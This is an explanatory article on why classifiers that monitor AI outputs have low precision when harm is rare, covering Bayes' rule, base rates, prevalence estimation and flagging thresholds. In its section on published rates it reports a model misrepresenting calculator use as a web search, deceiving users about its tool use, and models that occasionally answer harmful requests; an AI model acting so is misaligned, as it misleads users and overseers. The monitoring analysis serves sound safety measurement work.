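# The precision of classifiers that flag rare harmful AI outputs

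## What is precision, and why does rarity lower it?

Companies that run large language models often use a second program, called a *monitor*, to check what the model writes. A monitor is a classifier that scores the model's outputs and flags some of them as harmful. Depending on the product, a flag may block the output, send it to a human reviewer or count against the user's account. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. For a reviewer who opens a flagged output knowing nothing else about it, precision is the probability that the output is harmful.

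People usually judge a monitor by the share of harmful outputs it catches, which can be very different from its precision. If harmful outputs are rare enough, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless outputs can still produce 99 false flags out of every 100. This is because there are so many harmless outputs that 1% of them is far more than 95% of the harmful ones.

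The example used throughout is an AI system that produces a million outputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, giving 100 harmful outputs and 999,900 harmless ones. The 1 in 10,000 rate is an assumption chosen to keep the counts round, and the rate for real systems has to be measured. The numbers calculated from it below don't describe any actual monitor.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

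A monitor gives each output a numerical *score* and flags the output if its score is at or above a chosen *threshold*. A flagged output is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive if it is harmless. An unflagged output is a false negative, or miss, if it is harmful and a true negative if it is harmless.

*Recall*, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, because the monitor flags more outputs of each kind. Plotting recall against the FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under that curve, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that a random harmful output scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a monitor that ranks every harmful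 output above every harmless one.

None of these three measures depends on the *base rate*, written π, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful. An evaluator can measure recall on a set of harmful outputs and the false-positive rate on a set of harmless ones, and the relative size of the sets doesn't affect either result. Precision does depend on their relative size, because it is calculated from the flags in both sets combined.

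### The formula, and the same thing in odds

Precision is a conditional probability, the probability that an output is harmful given that the monitor flagged it. Recall has the condition the other way round: it is the probability of a flag given that the output is harmful. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

P(harmful | flag) = P(harmful) × P(flag | harmful) / P(flag)

The top of the fraction is π·TPR. The bottom is the probability of a flag from any source, and there are two sources. Harmful outputs make up a share π of the total and draw flags at the rate TPR; harmless outputs make up the remaining 1 − π and draw flags at the rate FPR. Hence

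precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A monitor with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 95 of the 100 harmful outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The reviewers would receive 10,094 flags, of which 95 are correct, so precision would be 0.9%.

The odds form of the formula makes it easier to see where that figure comes from. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. Dividing precision by one minus precision cancels the clumsy denominator and leaves a plain product:

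posterior odds = prior odds × TPR/FPR

The prior odds, π/(1 − π), are the odds that an output is harmful before its score is known. The posterior odds are those odds once the output has been flagged. The ratio TPR/FPR is the *likelihood ratio* of a flag, which is how many times more probable a flag is for a harmful output than for a harmless one. Here it is 95, so the posterior odds are 95 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 105.

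The flag is strong evidence of harm. It raises the probability of harm about 94-fold, from 0.01% to 0.94%, and lets reviewers find 95 of the 100 harmful outputs by reading about 1% of the traffic. Precision is still low because harmful outputs were so rare to begin with. Whether the flagged outputs are worth reading depends on how bad false flags and misses are, which the formula doesn't account for.

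The same monitor looks excellent on a typical test set. If half the items are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and precision is 99%. With the monitor unchanged, precision falls to 49% at a base rate of 1 in 100, 8.7% at 1 in 1,000, and the 0.9% above at 1 in 10,000. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, a paper on predicting events such as cardiac arrest in hospital, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) state that if recall and the false-positive rate are fixed, precision approaches zero as the base rate does.

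Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a monitor classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. Bulgakov and Turchin point out that when 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that always predicts "no event" is 99% accurate but finds nothing. In the running example, a monitor that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate, so it ranks above the monitor that finds 95 of the 100 harmful outputs, which is 99.0% accurate.

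### Why the false-positive rate matters more than recall

To reach 50% precision, a classifier can raise no more false flags than true ones. With 95 true flags, that allows 95 false ones among 999,900 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%. A precision of 90% allows one false flag for every nine true ones, which means at most 10 false flags, or a rate of about 0.001%. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% by a factor of about 100 to reach 50% precision, and by a factor of nearly 1,000 to reach 90%.

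As a rule of thumb, most flags are false when the false-positive rate exceeds the base rate multiplied by recall. (The exact threshold is the prior odds multiplied by recall, which is nearly the same when harm is rare.) A false-positive rate of 1% therefore needs to be compared with the frequency of harm.

Raising recall cannot improve precision as much as lowering the false-positive rate can. Going from 95% to 100% recall adds five true flags to a total of about ten thousand flags, which raises precision from 0.94% to 0.99%. The table compares the effects of recall and the false-positive rate in the running example.

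| False-positive rate | False flags per million outputs | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Precision at 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 4.8% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 83% | 90% | 91% |

Down each column, each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate at first raises precision nearly tenfold. While false flags vastly outnumber true ones, they make up almost all of the formula's denominator, so precision is roughly π·TPR/FPR. The gains shrink only once true flags make up a substantial share of all flags, since precision cannot exceed 100%. Across each row, doubling recall from 50% to 100% at most doubles precision.

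Doubling recall and halving the false-positive rate each double the posterior odds that a flagged output is harmful. The false-positive rate has more room to improve, because recall can't exceed 100% and a decent monitor is already close to that, while the false-positive rate can in principle fall by many factors of ten.

This also means that it can be worth giving up some recall to gain precision. A monitor with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% misses half the harmful outputs, but its precision is 33%, about 35 times that of the monitor we began with. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. How much precision this gains for a given loss of recall depends on how far the scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlap.

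### The base-rate fallacy

Mistaking recall for precision is an old error. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen discussed it in a 1955 article on diagnostic testing, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, where a "sign" was a test result that pointed to a diagnosis. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later article in *Psychological Science*, recounts that Meehl and Rosen had noticed their colleagues tended to equate the probability of the sign given the diagnosis (recall) with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign (precision). Equating them ignores the base rate, which is how common the diagnosis is. Many later experiments found the same neglect in hypothetical judgments. Others found that people made some use of base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and then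 even irrelevant base rates swayed their answers.

This neglect is called the *base-rate fallacy*. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and a longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He introduced it with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

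An intrusion detection system is similar to an AI monitor. It reads a computer's logs and raises an alarm when the activity looks like a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving about 10 records, based on an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave. Twenty records in a million is a base rate of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the rate in the running example.

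He then calculated precision, which he called the Bayesian detection rate. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. Cutting recall to a more realistic 70% lowers it only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2% even with perfect recall. At that rate, if every ten records count as one event, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

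One security officer could probably investigate 102 alarms a day. Axelsson worried that the officer would stop investigating them, and he thought operators might stop trusting the alarms well before that, once half of them were false. His evidence was indirect because nobody had done the experiment in intrusion detection. It came from studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships.

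He concluded that such a system's performance depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises intrusions. He therefore argued that one should measure false alarms against the expected number of intrusions, not the number of possible false alarms. In the running example, the 9,999 false flags are only 1% of the harmless outputs, but they are about 100 times the number of harmful ones.

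In the journal version, Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, and he estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be correct. All the anomaly detectors in his weaker group, which flag whatever is unusual, missed the requirement by at least a factor of ten. Some other systems came close to meeting it, including the best of the signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack. Where a source gave a range, Axelsson used the most favorable figure, and he left open whether the good results would hold in real use.

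The target of 1 in 100,000 depends on his estimates of the probabilities, which he called subjective. If intrusions were ten times as common, the tolerable false-alarm rate would be ten times higher. The finding that false alarms dominate depends less on those estimates, since it requires only that intrusions be rare. He expected them to stay rare because faster computers would produce more log data and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

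Axelsson also calculated the probability that all is well when there is no alarm, and found it close to 1 whatever the detector's recall. In the running example, 5 of the 989,906 unflagged outputs are harmful, so an unflagged output is 99.9995% likely to be harmless. This figure is high mainly because harmful outputs are rare, since an output picked at random is already 99.99% likely to be harmless.

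### A hundred billion web pages

The same arithmetic applies to text classifiers at a much larger scale. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to collect text from the web in hundreds of less common languages. The classifier labelled each sentence with a language, so the rare "positive" was a sentence in a language such as Oromo or Aymara.

*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. On a balanced development set, a classifier for one language has 99% precision, 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It is then run on a web of 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in that language. The classifier finds 9,900 of those pages but also wrongly flags 10 million others, so its precision is just under 0.1%. Its false-positive rate is a hundred times lower than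 that of the monitor in the running example, but still far too high for a base rate of 1 in 10 million.

The 99% precision and the 0.01% false-positive rate are consistent if "balanced" means equal amounts of about a hundred languages, each of which contributes its own false positives (arithmetic). On a set split evenly between two classes, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of 99.99%, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of classes it was measured on.

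Dent and colleagues also give an example that suits the odds form. Suppose 40% of texts are in English and one in a million is in some rare language, and a given text is 100 times more probable under the rare language than under English. The prior odds against the rare language are 400,000 to 1. The evidence divides those odds by 100, which still leaves them at 4,000 to 1 in favor of English.

Caswell and colleagues ran a 224-language classifier over a web crawl of roughly 100 billion documents. On held-out test data, the classifier's median F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 96.8%. Fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, then judged samples of 100 to 1,000 sentences from the crawl. For the median language, only 5.5% of the sampled sentences were in the language the classifier had named.

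Besides rarity, precision was low because the classifier made kinds of mistakes on messy web text that it had rarely made on clean test text. For example, half of the supposed Oromo corpus consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because fragments of that word are common in Oromo. The 5.5% therefore reflects both a low base rate and a false-positive rate that was higher on web text than on test text, and the crawl does not separate the two effects. Filtering the crawl with an improved classifier raised median precision to 71.2% while keeping 98.7% recall on clean test data, as one would expect if false positives were the main problem. The gain varied widely by language. Precision rose from 2.1% to 94.6% for Aymara, but only from 2% to 16% for Swiss German.

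Caswell and colleagues recommend that evaluations focus on recall and the false-positive rate. Anyone with an estimate of the base rate can compute precision from these two numbers. They caution that the false-positive rate does not depend on how rare the target is, but does depend on the mix of non-target examples. A classifier that mistakes English for Nigerian Pidgin has a much higher false-positive rate on a web full of English than on a test set with equal amounts of every language, so they recommend reporting the rate separately for each major language.

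## How rare are harmful outputs, and can a monitor measure it?

Published rates of harm range from about 1 in 10,000, the rate assumed in the running example, to 2 in 5, but most of them don't measure how often harmful outputs occur in ordinary use.

### Published rates and what they count

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether monitors can predict that an AI agent's plan will end in an unethical act, uses a base rate of 8% to calculate precision. This is the approximate share of user queries that were malicious in 2023 and 2024 research on real chatbot conversations, so it describes what people asked for, not what the model did. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and call the figure only the closest proxy. Raising the base rate to 8% would increase the precision of the monitor in the running example from 0.9% to 89% (arithmetic).

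*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which presents a classifier of unsafe prompts for Taiwan, reports a similar figure. Of the 18,134 prompts in its dataset, 7.18% were unsafe. The paper describes this share as comparable to the one in ToxicChat, a 2023 collection of chatbot conversations that is also one of the two sources for the 8%, so the two figures are not independent. The 7.18% is also not a rate measured in real traffic. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, 621 were posts from a discussion forum, 633 were safe prompts that a language model had made unsafe, and only 48 came from the logs of a real chatbot. Those logs held 21,012 distinct prompts, and human annotators read only the 930 that an automatic filter had picked out. Unsafe prompts were thus 0.23% of the logs (48 of 21,012), about a thirtieth of the share in the finished dataset, though the true share is higher if the filter missed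 any.

AI companies have better data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. For signs of possible psychosis or mania, the shares were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, they were 0.15% and 0.03%. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods change.

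These are signs of distress, and an output is harmful only if the reply is also bad. In a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated graders marked 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies as compliant. If the other 9% carried over to the 0.05% of messages in real traffic that show these signs, about 1 in 22,000 messages would get a bad reply of this kind. That estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty and says the error rates do not represent average traffic.

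*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a published base rate for outputs. The OpenAI team measured how often models in the GPT-5 series misbehaved in ChatGPT, using a grader model to judge one reply in each conversation. The 20 categories of misbehavior included disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", which means using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 2,800. The chart of GPT-5.4's rates has a scale from 1 to 100 per 100,000, so the running example's 10 per 100,000 is a plausible order of magnitude for one category. The data excluded business customers, API traffic, the Codex coding product, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users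 who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Rates in that traffic could be quite different.

Rates are far higher in benchmarks. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), 918 of 2,304 agent runs (40%) contained a violation, and even the four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested each model on about 100 conversations and found inappropriate content in 10% to 16% of them, depending on the model.

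| Source | Unit and definition | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* | Benchmark runs with a violation | 40,000 |
| *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* | Benchmark conversations with inappropriate content | 10,000 to 16,000 |
| *PreAct-Bench* | Malicious user queries | about 8,000 |
| Chu and colleagues | Unsafe prompts in a constructed dataset | 7,180 |
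| Chu and colleagues | Unsafe prompts found in chatbot logs | at least 230 |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 150 |
| OpenAI | Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 50 |
| Williams and colleagues | Replies with calculator hacking | 35 |
| OpenAI | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 10 |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from how people chose the cases. A benchmark concentrates on situations where something might go wrong, while ordinary traffic is mostly harmless requests. The rates also depend on whether they count users or messages. A person who sends one alarming message and a hundred ordinary ones counts as one alarming user, but only 1 in 101 of their messages is alarming. Definitions of harm differ too. Calculator hacking, for example, is much milder than giving instructions for self-harm. A base rate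 is only useful for calculating a monitor's precision if it uses the same unit and definition of harm as the monitor.

### Counting flags

A company that already runs a monitor might hope to read the base rate off its flags. The trouble is that the flag rate, which is the bottom of the precision formula, includes false flags:

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Suppose a monitor in the running example has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones. The total, about 1,090 flags, is roughly eleven times the actual number of harmful outputs.

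The flag count is not much better for tracking trends. If the number of harmful outputs doubled to 200, flags would rise only from 1,090 to 1,180. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% would add 100 flags, slightly more than the 90 added by the doubling. If there were no harmful outputs, the monitor would still raise about 1,000 flags.

The number of flags can also understate the number of harmful outputs. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the same monitor would raise 10 false flags and miss 10 harmful outputs, so its total of 100 flags would match the number of harmful outputs only by coincidence. At an even lower false-positive rate, the total would be too low.

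This makes alert counts hard to interpret. OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from its internal coding agents, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is fewer than 1 alert per 10,000 trajectories, but many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. OpenAI says the monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is some evidence of good recall, though only for misbehavior that an employee could notice.

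The ChatGPT rates are also flag rates, because a grader model produced them. Williams and colleagues say they validated their graders but that the graders may be imperfect. A grader with a false-positive rate of only 0.01% would flag about 10 of every 100,000 replies even if none were harmful.

### Correcting for the monitor's errors

If the monitor's recall and false-positive rate are known, one can solve the flag-rate formula for π:

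π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 article by W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from a screening test. The numerator removes the false flags, and the denominator corrects for the harmful outputs the monitor missed. In the example, the flag rate is 0.109%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.009%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct rate of 0.01%.

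The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 0.1% but a validation test put it at 0.09%. The formula then gives 211 harmful outputs per million instead of the true 100. If the test put it at 0.11%, the formula gives minus 11. A 10% error in recall, by contrast, changes the estimate by only about 10%.

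To estimate the base rate to within 10% with 95% confidence, one would need to measure the monitor's false-positive rate on about 47 million outputs known to be harmless. Labelling a random sample of the traffic to the same accuracy would take about 3.8 million outputs, so the correction takes more outputs than the direct measurement it was supposed to replace (arithmetic). Both figures account only for sampling error. The false-positive rate can also be much higher on real data than on test data, as Caswell and colleagues found with their language classifier. The correction works far better when harm is common, because at a base rate of 8% the same 10% error in the false-positive rate hardly matters.

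Reviewing the flagged outputs is an easier way to estimate how many outputs are harmful. If someone labels all 1,090 flagged outputs and finds 90 harmful ones, dividing 90 by the recall of 90% gives a total of 100. This calculation doesn't require the false-positive rate, but it still requires the recall, which reviewers can't learn from the flagged outputs alone because the harmful outputs the classifier missed are all unflagged.

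### Sampling by score

The way to find those misses is to label some low-scoring outputs too, while still spending most of the effort where harm is likely. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. It estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. One violating image with a million views therefore counts as a million violating views. The main version works as follows:

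1. Each item that users saw that day gets a weight, which is its number of views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models.
2. The system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. Low-scoring items have a small chance, but not zero.
3. A language model that can read text and images labels each sampled item according to the written policy. The risk score plays no part in the label.
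4. The system corrects for the uneven chances by dividing each item's views by its probability of selection. An item with a tenth of the chance counts ten times as much.

In symbols, if C is an item's views, p its probability of selection and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

prevalence = Σ(C·Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

where both sums run over the sampled items. A poor risk score makes the estimate noisier, but does not push it systematically up or down.

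In a simplified version for the running example, suppose there is money to label 10,000 outputs. A plain random sample of that size would contain one harmful output on average. Instead, one could label all 1,090 flagged outputs, which include 90 harmful ones, and a random 8,910 of the rest, each of which then represents about 112 unflagged outputs. The unflagged group contains 10 more harmful outputs, but about eleven times in twelve the sample includes none of them and the estimate is 90. Otherwise the estimate is 202 or more, so a single label on a low-scoring output can more than double it. The average estimate is the correct 100, and the typical error is about a third of what a plain random sample would give (arithmetic).

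Dobi and colleagues report the same weakness. When violations are very rare, a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate. But over a year of daily runs, weighting by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, the system could detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. In a simulation with 300,000 items and a base rate of 0.5%, the method gave narrower confidence intervals with negligible bias. That base rate is fifty times the one in the running example, and Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work at 1 in 10,000.

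Sampling by score also doesn't correct wrong labels. On test sets labelled by experts, the language model's F1 score was within about 0.5% of human reviewers', but such a comparison can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.01%, that would produce about ten false positives for every harmful output. Dobi and colleagues mention the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but prefer to track the labeller's error rates over time. They found that in many policy areas, labelling quality and shifts in the mix of topics, neither of which more labels would fix, caused more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error did.

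### Estimating the rate before release

A developer may want to know the rate before a model has any traffic. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement, which they graded. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the same work, states that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Some were much worse. The prediction for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough. The post adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

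For rarer outputs, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a narrower quantity, the probability that a model answers a particular query harmfully. Because models choose their words partly at random, a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74.0% got at least one harmful answer when it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

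Brute force of this kind takes a lot of computation. If the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues instead used *importance sampling*. They drew answers from a second model that is harmful more often, then corrected for the difference. They made the second model by steering the first, which involved computing a direction in the model's internal activations that separates safe from unsafe text and pushing the activations along it as the model wrote. To keep the two models similar, they could blend their next-word probabilities, or have the steered model begin an answer and the original finish it. They chose the settings with an automatic search over a tenth of the requests.

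A judge model then marked each sampled answer as harmful or not, and each harmful answer received the weight

weight = P(answer | original model) / P(answer | steered model)

The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of sampled answers, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. If the steered model answers harmfully half the time and the original does so 1 time in 10,000, harmful answers have an average weight of 1/5,000. They make up half the sample, so the estimate is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

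With 1,000 answers per request, the results generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimate the overall saving at 10 to 20 times, and say 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But the same judge marked the answers in both methods, so their agreement is no evidence that the judge was right. If the judge wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look about eleven times as high under either method.

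Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, generate rare outputs without steering. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favors the rare property. They tried this only on a tiny model trained on children's stories, looking for texts that were hard to read or had an unusually high or low probability.

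The base rate of harmful answers is an average over the queries that users really send, and a few queries can dominate it. If 1 query in 1,000 has a 10% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have almost none, the base rate is about 1 in 10,000. Small changes in wording can greatly change a query's chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would answer harmfully was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 rephrasings.

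Angell and colleagues also showed that estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests could predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rephrasings of the same request on both sides. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only small models without extended reasoning. All the requests in this part of the work were harmful, but a base rate would have to come from ordinary user prompts. They leave the extension to such prompts to future work.

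## When should a monitor flag an output?

An operator can use an estimate of the base rate to turn a monitor's evidence into a probability that an output is harmful. The probability needed to justify acting depends on how bad it is to flag a harmless output and how bad it is to miss a harmful one.

### The Bayes decision rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an output has a posterior probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average, because the flag is false with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone costs p·C_FN on average. Flagging is cheaper when p·C_FN is greater than (1 − p)·C_FP, which rearranges to

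p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the *Bayes decision rule* for two classes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version, choosing the class with the lowest expected cost. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 80% if a false flag is four times as costly as a miss, and 20% if the reverse is true. At 20%, the rule flags many outputs that are probably harmless. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) gives the example of refusing a large credit card transaction, which can be rational even if the transaction is most likely legitimate.

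Because posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the same rule can be written as a threshold on the evidence:

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π)/π

The likelihood ratio here is the one for the output's own score. In the running example, (1 − π)/π is 9,999, so if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the monitor should flag an output only when its likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, a ratio of about 10 is enough.

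If a false alarm is as bad as a missed harmful output, the best rule for flagging is the one that makes the fewest mistakes, which is also the most accurate. When one output in 10,000 is harmful, that rule flags an output only if the evidence of harm is at least as strong as 9,999 to 1. Some monitors never produce evidence that strong, because the scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlap too much. The most accurate rule for such a monitor is to flag nothing, which is 99.99% accurate.

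Accuracy is the wrong target because it treats a miss as no worse than a false flag. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) expresses the overall error rate as the sum of the two error rates, each weighted by how common its class is. In the running example, the miss rate has a weight of only 0.0001.

Feng and colleagues mention a fallback for cases where nobody can say how much worse a miss is than a false flag, which is to set that ratio equal to the ratio of harmless to harmful outputs. This is as arbitrary as treating the two errors as equally bad. A miss would count 9,999 times as much as a false flag, so the required likelihood ratio would fall to 1, and the monitor would flag every output that was even slightly more likely than average to be harmful.

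The rule also needs scores that are real probabilities. A monitor is *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the outputs it scores at 0.3 are harmful. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that without calibration the cost-based threshold is no longer optimal, so the operator has to recalibrate the scores or test thresholds on labelled data to find a better one. A monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs has this problem because its scores reflect a base rate of 50%. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a formula that corrects for this. In the running example, the formula moves the equal-cost threshold on such a monitor's score from 0.5 to 0.9999 (arithmetic).

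### The last flag and the average flag

The Bayes threshold applies to each output separately, while precision is an average over everything flagged. The two can be far apart. Suppose a monitor sorts the million outputs into four bands by score:

| Score band | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| High | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Middle | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
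| Low | 10 | 997,640 | 0.001% |

If a miss is 39 times as bad as a false flag, a monitor should flag an output when its chance of being harmful is above 1/40, or 2.5%. Outputs in the middle band have only a 1% chance, so flagging them does more harm than good, even though flagging the top three bands together gives a precision of 3.8%. If each false flag counts as one unit of harm, flagging the top three bands prevents misses worth 3,510 units and produces 2,260 false flags, for a net gain of 1,250 units. Flagging only the top two prevents misses worth 2,730 units and produces 280 false flags, for a net gain of 2,450.

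An operator who checks only precision would miss this, because precision averages the good flags in the top band with the bad ones in the middle. Precision is still the right figure for deciding whether to act on a given set of flags or ignore them all. Acting is better if their precision exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), which in this use is called the *break-even precision*. The monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.94%, so it breaks even if a miss is about 105 times as bad as a false flag.

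Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured the two costs instead of assuming them. The study concerns errors in mathematical reasoning, not harm. Theron took partial solutions written by four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, some ending in a wrong step and some sound so far. After the last step he inserted a tag giving the model's confidence as 10%, and compared the results with those from a tag of 95%. The low tag helped models recover from wrong steps, but it also led them to abandon sound reasoning. Hence

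break-even precision = loss on sound steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound steps)

One model, Qwen2.5-7B, was instructed to recheck its work when a tag marked its confidence as low. The low-confidence tag raised its share of correct answers from 23.0% to 38.0% after a wrong step and lowered it from 89.8% to 84.0% after a sound one. The break-even precision was 27.7%, so a monitor whose flags were wrong 70% of the time would still have improved the results. Under the same instructions, Mistral-7B gained only 2.5 points after wrong steps and lost 11.0 after sound ones, so it needed a precision of 81.4%. The lowest break-even precision, 20.5% for Phi-4, is uncertain because that model's loss after sound steps was not statistically significant.

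These figures are for a single intervention at a known place. Theron points out that a monitor checking every step can do damage before any error occurs. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, it would wrongly interrupt about 23% of solutions within the first five correct steps.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

An operator who cannot quantify the harm from false positives and false negatives can instead limit the rate of one of them, for instance by allowing a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% and seeking the highest recall within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the solution in 1933. According to the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, the operator achieves the highest possible recall by flagging the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios until the false-positive rate reaches the limit.

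Flagging a group of similar outputs increases both recall and the false-positive rate, and the likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit increase in the false-positive rate. An operator with a fixed limit on the false-positive rate therefore gets the most recall by flagging the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios first. If many outputs tie at the cutoff, the operator may have to flag a random share of them to reach the limit exactly. A monitor's score achieves the most recall only if it ranks outputs in the same order as the true likelihood ratio.

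The Bayes rule also flags every output above a likelihood-ratio cutoff, so the two approaches rank outputs identically and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Any budget therefore implies how much worse a miss is than a false flag. If the budget in the running example runs out at a likelihood ratio of 100, the operator is acting as though a miss were about 100 times as bad as a false flag. An operator who is unwilling to choose this ratio directly can at least check whether the implied one is absurd.

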